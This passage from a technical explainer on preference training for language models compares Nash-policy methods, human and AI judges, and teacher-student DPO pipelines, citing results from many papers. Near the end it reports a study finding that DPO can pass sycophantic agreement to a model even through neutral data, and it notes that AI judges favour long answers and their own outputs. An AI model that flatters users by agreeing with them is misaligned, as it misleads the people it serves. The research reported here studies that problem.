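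An inaccurate judge creates a different problem, and *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) shows how much harm it can do in a method that needs no training. The model writes N answers, the judge compares every pair, and a linear program finds the Nash policy, a mixture of those answers from which the system draws its reply. With 64 answers per prompt, the method raised a Llama-3 model's win rate against HelpSteer2's reference answers from 44.1% to 68.8%.

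A policy's gap is twice the amount by which its strongest opponent's win rate against it exceeds 50%. Hosseini and colleagues prove that their method's gap is at most 3εC, given enough samples, where ε is the judge's root-mean-square error and C is 1 divided by the probability of the model's rarest answer. With 100 equally likely answers, C is 100, so the bound is below the largest possible gap of 1 only if the judge's error is below a third of a percentage point. They also prove that no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor in the worst case. In their example, the judge predicts that one answer narrowly beats all the others, but a second answer might actually beat the first by a narrow margin, and the judge's verdicts would not reveal this.

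With scores, the equivalent limit grows only with the square root of coverage and depends on the coverage of one good policy instead of all policies. A method that allows for cyclic preferences is therefore more vulnerable to the judge's errors.

Judges can also be too confident. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S-SPPO*, found that PairRM often gave one of two nearly identical answers an extreme win rate. SPPO treats these numbers as exact targets, so it pushes the model to separate answers that mean the same thing. Their remedy measures the similarity S of the two answers with a separate embedding model and shrinks the win rate p towards 50%:

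1/2 + (1 − S)(p − 1/2)

If S is 0.9, a win rate of 95% becomes 54.5%, and at τ = 0.001 the target for the log-ratio falls from 450 to 45. A second term in the loss pushes the model's internal representations of the two answers apart. S-SPPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 47.5% with Llama-3-8B. The correction could backfire on mathematics, however, because two solutions may differ by one digit and only one may be right, yet an embedding model represents them almost identically.

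In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) adjust the preference model as training proceeds. It splits the log-odds of each preference into a difference between two scores and a cyclic part, which it computes from a vector for each answer. They prove that a model of any fixed size that uses only the vectors, as an earlier one did, can't always represent an answer that beats every member of a cycle. Adding the scores solves this. In round t, they multiply the score part by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t, so the language model learns the overall ranking before the cycles.

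### Whether the game helps on real data

With a judge trained from Gemma-2B, Huang and colleagues' full method won 46.8% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user queries, while SPPO with a Bradley-Terry judge won 40.9%. But the method did best when it gave cycles little weight. In the three rounds, the weights were 0, 0.29 and 0.42 on the cyclic part and 2, 1.71 and 1.58 on the scores. Some of the gain could also come from larger score differences, which make the judge's verdicts more decisive.

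Their tests of the judges themselves show only a small benefit from modelling cycles. On RewardBench 2, where a judge mostly has to pick the best of four answers, the judges trained from Llama-3.1-8B had these accuracies:

| Preference model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry scores | 70.10% |
| Vectors only | 69.69% or 70.08%, depending on their size |
| Scores and vectors | 70.67% or 70.95%, depending on their size |

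Zhang and colleagues cite work by Ye and colleagues in which a pairwise preference model consistently beat a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on the same data. That result doesn't show that cyclic preferences explain the advantage, because processing two answers together may simply make their differences easier to detect.

COMAL's experiments with language models can't settle the matter either. Liu and colleagues simulated a diverse population by averaging the preference probabilities from two reward models. With equal weights, the average favours whichever answer has the higher total score from the two models. Majority preferences therefore follow the order of the total scores and can't form a cycle. Apart from ties, the Nash policy gives the answer with the highest total.

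COMAL still beat every other method tested, winning at least 60.2% of comparisons with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 56.9% with Qwen2.5-7B. But the judge in these comparisons had also supplied the training verdicts. When GPT-4 was the judge, repeated IPO beat COMAL on Arena-Hard with both models and on AlpacaEval with Qwen.

The strongest evidence in favour of the game-based methods comes from Zhang and colleagues, who trained the same Llama-3 model with four methods and the same preference model as the judge:

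| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated DPO | 28.3% | 31.9% | 8.34 |
| SPPO | 38.5% | 32.9% | 8.23 |
| INPO | 44.2% | 37.0% | 8.28 |
| ONPO | 48.6% | 36.4% | 8.40 |

The differences on AlpacaEval are large, but they don't isolate the effect of the game because DPO also uses a different kind of loss. Its loss keeps falling as the margin widens, while the other three methods use squared losses with finite targets. A clearer test would compare a cyclic judge with the closest Bradley-Terry judge, using the same loss and prompts where people's preferences are known to cycle.

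### Whether a Nash policy is a good target

Voting theorists call the Nash policy of this game a maximal lottery, and Hosseini and colleagues credit Maura-Rivero and colleagues (2025) with making the connection to alignment. A maximal lottery has some advantages over the Borda count, the voting rule that DPO and IPO follow. If one answer beats all the others, a maximal lottery always chooses it. It is also unaffected by near-copies, which a language model can produce for almost any answer. In the 36%, 27% and 36% mixture, replacing C with ten paraphrases would only divide C's share among them. Under DPO and IPO, extra copies of a weak answer can change which answer comes first.

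But if 51% of judges prefer A to B, the Nash policy always gives A, so the other 49% always get the answer they like less. The guarantee of winning half of all comparisons applies to the population as a whole, not to each person or group. A policy that gave A 51% of the time and B 49% would serve both groups in proportion to their size, and it would win 49.5% of its comparisons with the Nash policy. Like the Borda count, the Nash policy ignores how strongly people feel, so the chatbot in the earlier college admissions example would still neglect the few students who need the Pell Grant.

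When preferences form a cycle, the Nash policy can choose an answer less often after it becomes more popular. In the same three-answer example, suppose that A beats C 90% of the time instead of 80%. All three majorities are now equal, so the Nash policy gives each answer a third of the time. A's share falls from 36% to 33% because it beats C more often, while B's share rises even though its own comparisons haven't changed. DPO avoids this particular fault, as Holliday and colleagues' comparison with the Borda count showed.

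With a mixture, two users who ask the same question can also get different answers. That may be fine for suggestions about how to spend a Sunday, but less so for advice on a contested medical or legal question. Developers who avoid the randomness by always using the most likely answer lose the guarantee. In the example, A and C are tied as the most likely answers, and a model that always gave A would lose to B 90% of the time.

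## What self-generated and human-labelled contrasts each teach

Someone or something has to decide which answer in each pair is better, whether a method fits scores or looks for a Nash policy. That judge determines what counts as a mistake, but which mistakes the pairs contain depends on who or what wrote the answers. A pair can be both self-generated and human-labelled, as many of InstructGPT's were.

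| | A person's verdict | An AI verdict | A supplied winner | Order by construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the order measures | Which answer a person liked better | Which answer a model rated higher | Which answer came from the dataset | Which answer came from the stronger model or better prompt |
| Whose values it carries | The labellers' and their instructors' | The judge model's and its prompt writer's | Those of whoever wrote the supplied answers | Those of the developers who chose the two sources |
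| Typical error | Disagreement, which partly averages out | Bias that repeats across pairs | The model's own answer was better | The weaker source wrote the better answer |
| Coverage of current mistakes | Good if people keep labelling new answers | Good, because new labels are cheap | Good, because the model writes the losers | Poor, unless the model in training writes an answer |
| What limits improvement | What people can recognise, and how good the model's best answers are | What the judge can recognise, and how good the model's best answers are | The quality of the supplied answers | How well the gap between the sources tracks quality |
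| Cost per pair | $1 to $10 or more | Less than a cent | Writing the winner once | Generating two answers |

### When people and a model judge the same answers

To find out how the choice of judge affects training, researchers have to keep the answers fixed. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) had PaLM 2 Large, a Google model, label pairs of summaries and chatbot replies that people had already compared. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each to guide reinforcement learning on the same small language model. People evaluated the results.

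| Task | AI labels that match the human label | Reward model accuracy, human / AI labels | Result after training, human / AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 78.0% | 79.3% / 74.2% | Beat the starting model 73% / 71% of the time |
| Helpful dialogue | 69.1% | 76.0% / 67.8% | Beat the starting model 64% / 63% of the time |
| Harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 72.1% / 69.7% | 76% / 88% of replies harmless |

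The reward models trained on AI labels were worse at predicting human verdicts, but the final policies did just as well on summaries and helpfulness. In direct comparisons, people preferred the AI-trained policy 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue, or 47% and 50% after a correction for length. On harmlessness it did clearly better. (The 78% agreement on summaries is somewhat flattering, because the test used only pairs on which the human labeller had been confident.)

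Random errors in a judge's labels can weaken the learned preference without reversing it. Suppose 80% of people prefer one answer, and a judge reports a random person's verdict but flips it 30% of the time. The better answer still wins 62% of the time. This may be why a much smaller judge did nearly as well. PaLM 2 Extra-Small matched the human label on only 62.7% of summaries, but the policy trained on its labels still beat the starting model 68% of the time. Systematic errors, such as a preference for longer answers, don't average out.

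Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Adding AI labels to the human ones brought no improvement. The models in these experiments are now outdated, but the design is still unusually good because people judged the final policies and the AI-labelled and human-labelled arms used the same answers.

### What agreement rates measure

Later studies often report higher agreement than early ones. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), people agreed with one another on 62.7% of rankings and with GPT-3.5 on 60.5%. In *TaP* (2025), three doctoral students compared pairs of answers and agreed with one another almost 80% of the time. Their agreement with language models reached 90.33%, and the models agreed with one another over 90% of the time. The prompts, annotators and answers differ between these studies, so we can't credit the rise to better judges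 alone.

An AI judge can agree with people more often than they agree with one another. Suppose that each person independently gives the majority verdict with probability a. Two people then agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². If they agree 80% of the time, a is about 0.89, so a judge that always gave the majority verdict would agree with individuals 89% of the time. In the UltraFeedback test, Cui and colleagues likewise found that GPT-4 agreed more often with the majority of three annotators (68.6%) than with single annotators.

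An AI judge that always picks the majority's answer hides the size of the majority. Each pair looks unanimous, so DPO can keep lowering its loss by favouring the preferred answer more and more strongly. Human disagreement limits how far DPO moves the policy, and replacing people with a consistent model removes that limit. Lee and colleagues partly avoided the problem by training on the judge's probabilities, such as 60% to 40%, instead of its choices. However, those probabilities reflect the model's own uncertainty, which may not match the split among people.

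### Where people and models disagree

Miranda and colleagues built the MultiPref dataset to study which pairs developers should send to people and which to a model. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), it has 10,461 pairs, each with two verdicts from experts who have a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from crowdworkers. About 26% of the verdicts are ties.

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) compared these verdicts with GPT-4 Turbo's on the same pairs. Another model marked which answer showed more of a given trait, such as length. The table shows how strongly each set of verdicts was associated with the trait, from −1 to 1, where 0 means no link. If every pair differed in length, a score of 0.30 would mean choosing the longer answer 65% of the time, and 0.38 would mean 69%.

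| Trait | Experts | Crowdworkers | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 0.30 and 0.32 | 0.37 and 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22 and 0.23 | 0.25 and 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More formal language | 0.10 and 0.11 | 0.12 and 0.13 | 0.17 |

GPT-4 Turbo favoured all three traits most strongly, but the crowdworkers' preference for length was much closer to GPT-4 Turbo's than to the experts'. The label "human-labelled" is therefore less informative than it seems, because replacing crowdworkers with GPT-4 Turbo may change the length of the trained model's answers less than replacing them with experts. These findings are correlations, and longer answers may also contain more of what people wanted.

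There is less evidence about which kinds of prompt benefit most from human labels. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, human labels improved the reward model's accuracy by 8.2 points on helpful dialogue, 5.1 on summaries and 2.4 on harmlessness. Helpfulness is the most open-ended of the three, which may make it the hardest for another model to judge as the labellers did. However, the accuracy test favours the human labels, because the preferences used to score it came from the same labelling project. Lee and colleagues also recommend using trained human experts in high-stakes fields such as medicine, law and employment, though they didn't test this.

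Human labels also seem to add more on pairs where the models disagree. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) had language models vote on corrections to ungrammatical text, and compared their votes with those of four people on 100 pairs. When the people reached a consensus, the models' majority vote matched it 77.4% of the time if the models split 3–0, but only 57.9% if they split 2–1. The people chose corrections that rewrote the text 83.3% of the time, compared with 66.7% for the models, but this comparison seems to rest on about 12 pairs, so it is weak evidence.

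### Gains that come from a stronger teacher

An AI judge is often a stronger model than the one that wrote the supervised training data. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, argue that this explains most of the apparent benefit of AI feedback. They fine-tuned several pretrained models on answers from GPT-3.5, then ran DPO using GPT-4's preference judgements. For most models, DPO raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers to the same prompts, without DPO, did as well or better for every model. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers for fine-tuning and the preference judgements, DPO added little or nothing.

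This objection is serious because the set-up favoured DPO. GPT-4 provided the training verdicts and was also the final judge. Each training pair also included an answer from the teacher, which worked better than pairing two of the student's own answers.

A simulation suggests why imitation can work better than learning from comparisons. It has 100 possible answers, with the teacher's ranking around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Even with 500,000 correctly ordered pairs of the student's own answers, training at τ = 0.1 left the student worse than imitating the teacher did. The student rarely wrote a very good answer, so the pairs contained few to reinforce. If the student sometimes wrote answers above the teacher's level, training on such pairs could make it better than the teacher, which imitation can't do.

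Sharma and colleagues don't apply the objection to human feedback. People generally find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one, and a labeller may prefer detailed answers without having the time or knowledge to write them. But a language model can need more compute to judge two answers than to write one, because it has to read both first.

They also tested whether a model needs to learn from its own answers:

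| Model in training | Win rate with Llama 7B's answers | Win rate with Mistral 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Both models did slightly better with Mistral's answers, but the differences could be due to chance, and the choice of model mattered far more. Other studies do find that the answers matter. *AIR* (2025) got its best results from pairs that mixed the model's own answers with other models', with high scores overall and a moderate gap between the two. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) attributes most of the benefit of wider contrasts to better winners. That is hard to reconcile with delta learning, where winners no better than the model in training were enough to improve it.

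### Letting the student beat the teacher

SPIN always treats the supplied answer as the winner. In November 2026, Tsai and colleagues published an independent re-implementation of DNO's practical version and compared this rule with letting a judge pick the winner. In each of three rounds, the model in training (the student) wrote five answers to every prompt, and GPT-4o (the teacher) supplied a sixth. GPT-4o then scored all six from 0 to 6.

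The team paired each answer scoring at least 5, as the preferred answer, with every answer scoring at least 2 points lower. A student's answer had to score only 1 point higher than the teacher's to be preferred, because GPT-4o tends to rate its own answers highly. Each round ran DPO on these pairs at τ = 0.1, with the current model as the reference policy. Later rounds used new prompts and reused some pairs from earlier rounds.

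The table gives length-controlled win rates against GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4o as the judge, and average answer lengths in characters.

| | Llama 3.1 8B, win rate | Length | Mistral 7B, win rate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7% | 2,237 | 6.8% | 1,375 |
| Round 1 | 39.0% | 3,281 | 9.9% | 2,424 |
| Round 2 | 41.6% | 3,626 | 13.6% | 5,365 |
| Round 3 | 45.3% | 3,786 | 18.4% | 7,506 |

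Ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback's existing answers reached 37.0% for Llama and 7.1% for Mistral. The trained 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored higher than the 70-billion-parameter version, which got 41.4% on the same test. The whole process took about 126,000 GPT-4o calls and 35 to 45 hours, with training on four A100 GPUs.

Mistral's answers became more than five times as long, and the rating step did not control for length. About 5% of the final Llama model's answers reached or nearly reached the 4,096-token limit, so some were cut off.

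### Why a fixed winner goes wrong

The student soon caught up with the teacher on GPT-4o's own ratings. The last column shows how often the student's answer won in the selected pairs that set it against the teacher's. It is calculated from Tsai and colleagues' counts for Llama.

| Round | Student's average rating | Teacher's average rating | Student's share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.28 | 4.86 | 9% |
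| 2 | 4.43 | 4.42 | 47% |
| 3 | 4.52 | 4.26 | 56% |

Always marking the teacher's answer as the winner would have reversed GPT-4o's verdict on 9% of these pairs in the first round, and on more than half by the third. Assuming that the teacher wins is reasonable when the student is weak, but becomes less accurate as the student improves. Mistral improved more slowly, and its share of wins rose from 5% to 29%.

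The ratings exaggerate the change somewhat. The 1-point rule makes student wins easier to record. The teacher's average also fell, although GPT-4o wrote all the teacher's answers in advance. This may be because each round used different prompts, or because GPT-4o scored the answers side by side and stronger student answers made the teacher's look worse.

Tsai and colleagues then changed one part of the method at a time, in a separate set of Llama runs:

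| Version | Length-controlled win rate | Ordinary win rate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 43.9% | 41.8% | 5,324 |
| Teacher's answer always wins | 35.2% | 42.0% | 3,207 |
| Only pairs that the teacher won | 38.0% | 38.6% | 4,802 |
| No teacher answers | 37.0% | 40.9% | 2,648 |
| No pairs from earlier rounds | 35.0% | 41.6% | 2,489 |

On the length-controlled measure, the full method wins easily, and Rosset and colleagues had found the same order for the first three versions in the original DNO experiments. But on the ordinary win rate, the fixed-winner version did just as well as the full method. The advantage therefore depends on the correction for length, which nobody has validated for answers this long. (The last version also started from a different model. Its proper comparison is a run that scored 44.9% and 45.1% on the two measures.)

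Run-to-run differences are another problem. A run with the same 2-point lead but different code and a cap on training steps scored 37.7%, about 6 points below the full method in the table. Several of the table's effects are not much larger than that gap. The number of pairs seemed to matter little. The method scored 44.9% with 6,733 pairs, selected using one student answer per prompt, and 43.9% with 68,524 pairs, selected using five.

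The drop without teacher answers fits Sharma and colleagues' argument that much of the gain comes from the teacher. But the ordinary win rate fell by only 0.9 points, and Tsai and colleagues didn't test the argument directly by fine-tuning a model on GPT-4o's answers alone.

Training doesn't require GPT-4o as the judge. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, the student reached 40.1%, and its ordinary win rate was 47.5%, close to the 48.3% it reached with GPT-4o. With Mistral Large as the judge, the Mistral student reached 16.3%, or 82% of the original gain, though nearly all the improvement came in the first round. The team didn't record which model supplied the teacher's answers in these runs.

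All these results come from single training runs with models from 2024, and the study has no human evaluation. GPT-4o was the teacher, judge and opponent, so preference leakage may account for some of the improvement. The open-weight judges are only a partial check, because GPT-4o still judged the final answers.

### Making a few human labels go further

Generating another answer takes very little compute, so developers can produce far more pairs than people can label. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) proposes generating a large pool of answers first, then having people label only the pairs whose labels should most improve the policy after DPO.

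People can also supervise the AI judges. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used a small set of carefully checked human labels to find the pairs that their reward model got wrong. They retrieved up to eight similar unlabelled pairs for each of these, but only one for a pair that the model got right with 90% confidence. Language models then labelled the new pairs, with similar human-labelled examples in the prompt. After eight rounds, the team expanded the dataset to 26 million pairs without further human labels.

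Their best 8-billion-parameter reward models beat all earlier open reward models on seven benchmarks, and even the 0.6-billion-parameter one averaged 70.9, compared with 70.4 for GPT-4o as a judge. Human annotators made the final judgements, but they could consult language models, had to use a search engine for factual questions, and had a model run code to check whether it worked. Much of the value of the human labels may have come from this checking, since a quick personal preference between two plausible programs is a much weaker label.

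Another approach is to trust an AI judge only when it is confident. Afzali and colleagues compared labels from their small judges with human labels on the same pairs. Training on the 30% of pairs the judges were most confident about gave better results than training on all the pairs with human labels. Without this filter, the judges' labels beat human labels on the harmlessness data and on the combined dataset, but not on the helpfulness data alone. This fits Lee and colleagues' experiment, where human labels had a larger benefit for helpfulness. The comparison is not fully controlled, because each supervised starting model had been trained on the winners from its own set of labels.

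Keeping only confident or unanimous verdicts removes many of the pairs on which people would disagree, so the trained model learns mostly from easy cases. Under DPO, this filtering also makes the remaining preferences look more one-sided than those of the population.

### What developers of open models use

Recent open models mostly get their contrasts from other models. In his 2026 lecture on DPO, Lambert describes four recipes:

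| Model | Release | Contrastive training |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM 3 | July 2025 | DPO on reasoning traces after supervised fine-tuning |
| Olmo 3 | November 2025 | DPO on reasoning traces, with pairs from delta learning |
| LFM2 | November 2025 | Length-normalised DPO on semi-online data |
| Nemotron 3 | December 2025 | DPO together with a loss on single answers, using scores from a generative reward model |

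Semi-online data come from a version of the model that developers update only periodically. A generative reward model is a language model that writes its evaluation as text. After DPO, LFM2 went through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check, such as comparison with the known answer to a mathematics problem, replaces the judge. Lambert mentions no new human verdicts in any of the four recipes.

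*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) counts 259,786 pairs in the DPO dataset for the instruction-following version of Olmo 3, of which 124,942 (48%) are unjudged pairs from delta learning. Among the 9,895 pairs in which exactly one answer agreed with the user, the agreeing answer was the chosen one only 34% of the time, so on average the dataset discourages agreement. Yet the study reports that DPO can pass on sycophantic agreement even through neutral data. Checking each pair for an unwanted trait may therefore not be enough to keep that trait out of the model.

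The Olmo settings in that study include τ = 5. Because the loss averages the log-ratio over tokens, this has the same effect for two 200-token answers as τ = 0.025 in ordinary DPO, so the pull towards the reference policy is much weaker than a value of 5 suggests.

Lambert thinks DPO can produce a good model, but not the best one. He thinks it works especially well in recipes like Olmo's, which combine training data from many teacher models. In his view, most laboratories now have the engineering resources for methods with higher peak performance. He also reports that including some of the model's own answers helped in Tülu 3. Developers who no longer pay people to compare answers may therefore still want to include some answers written by the model they are training.
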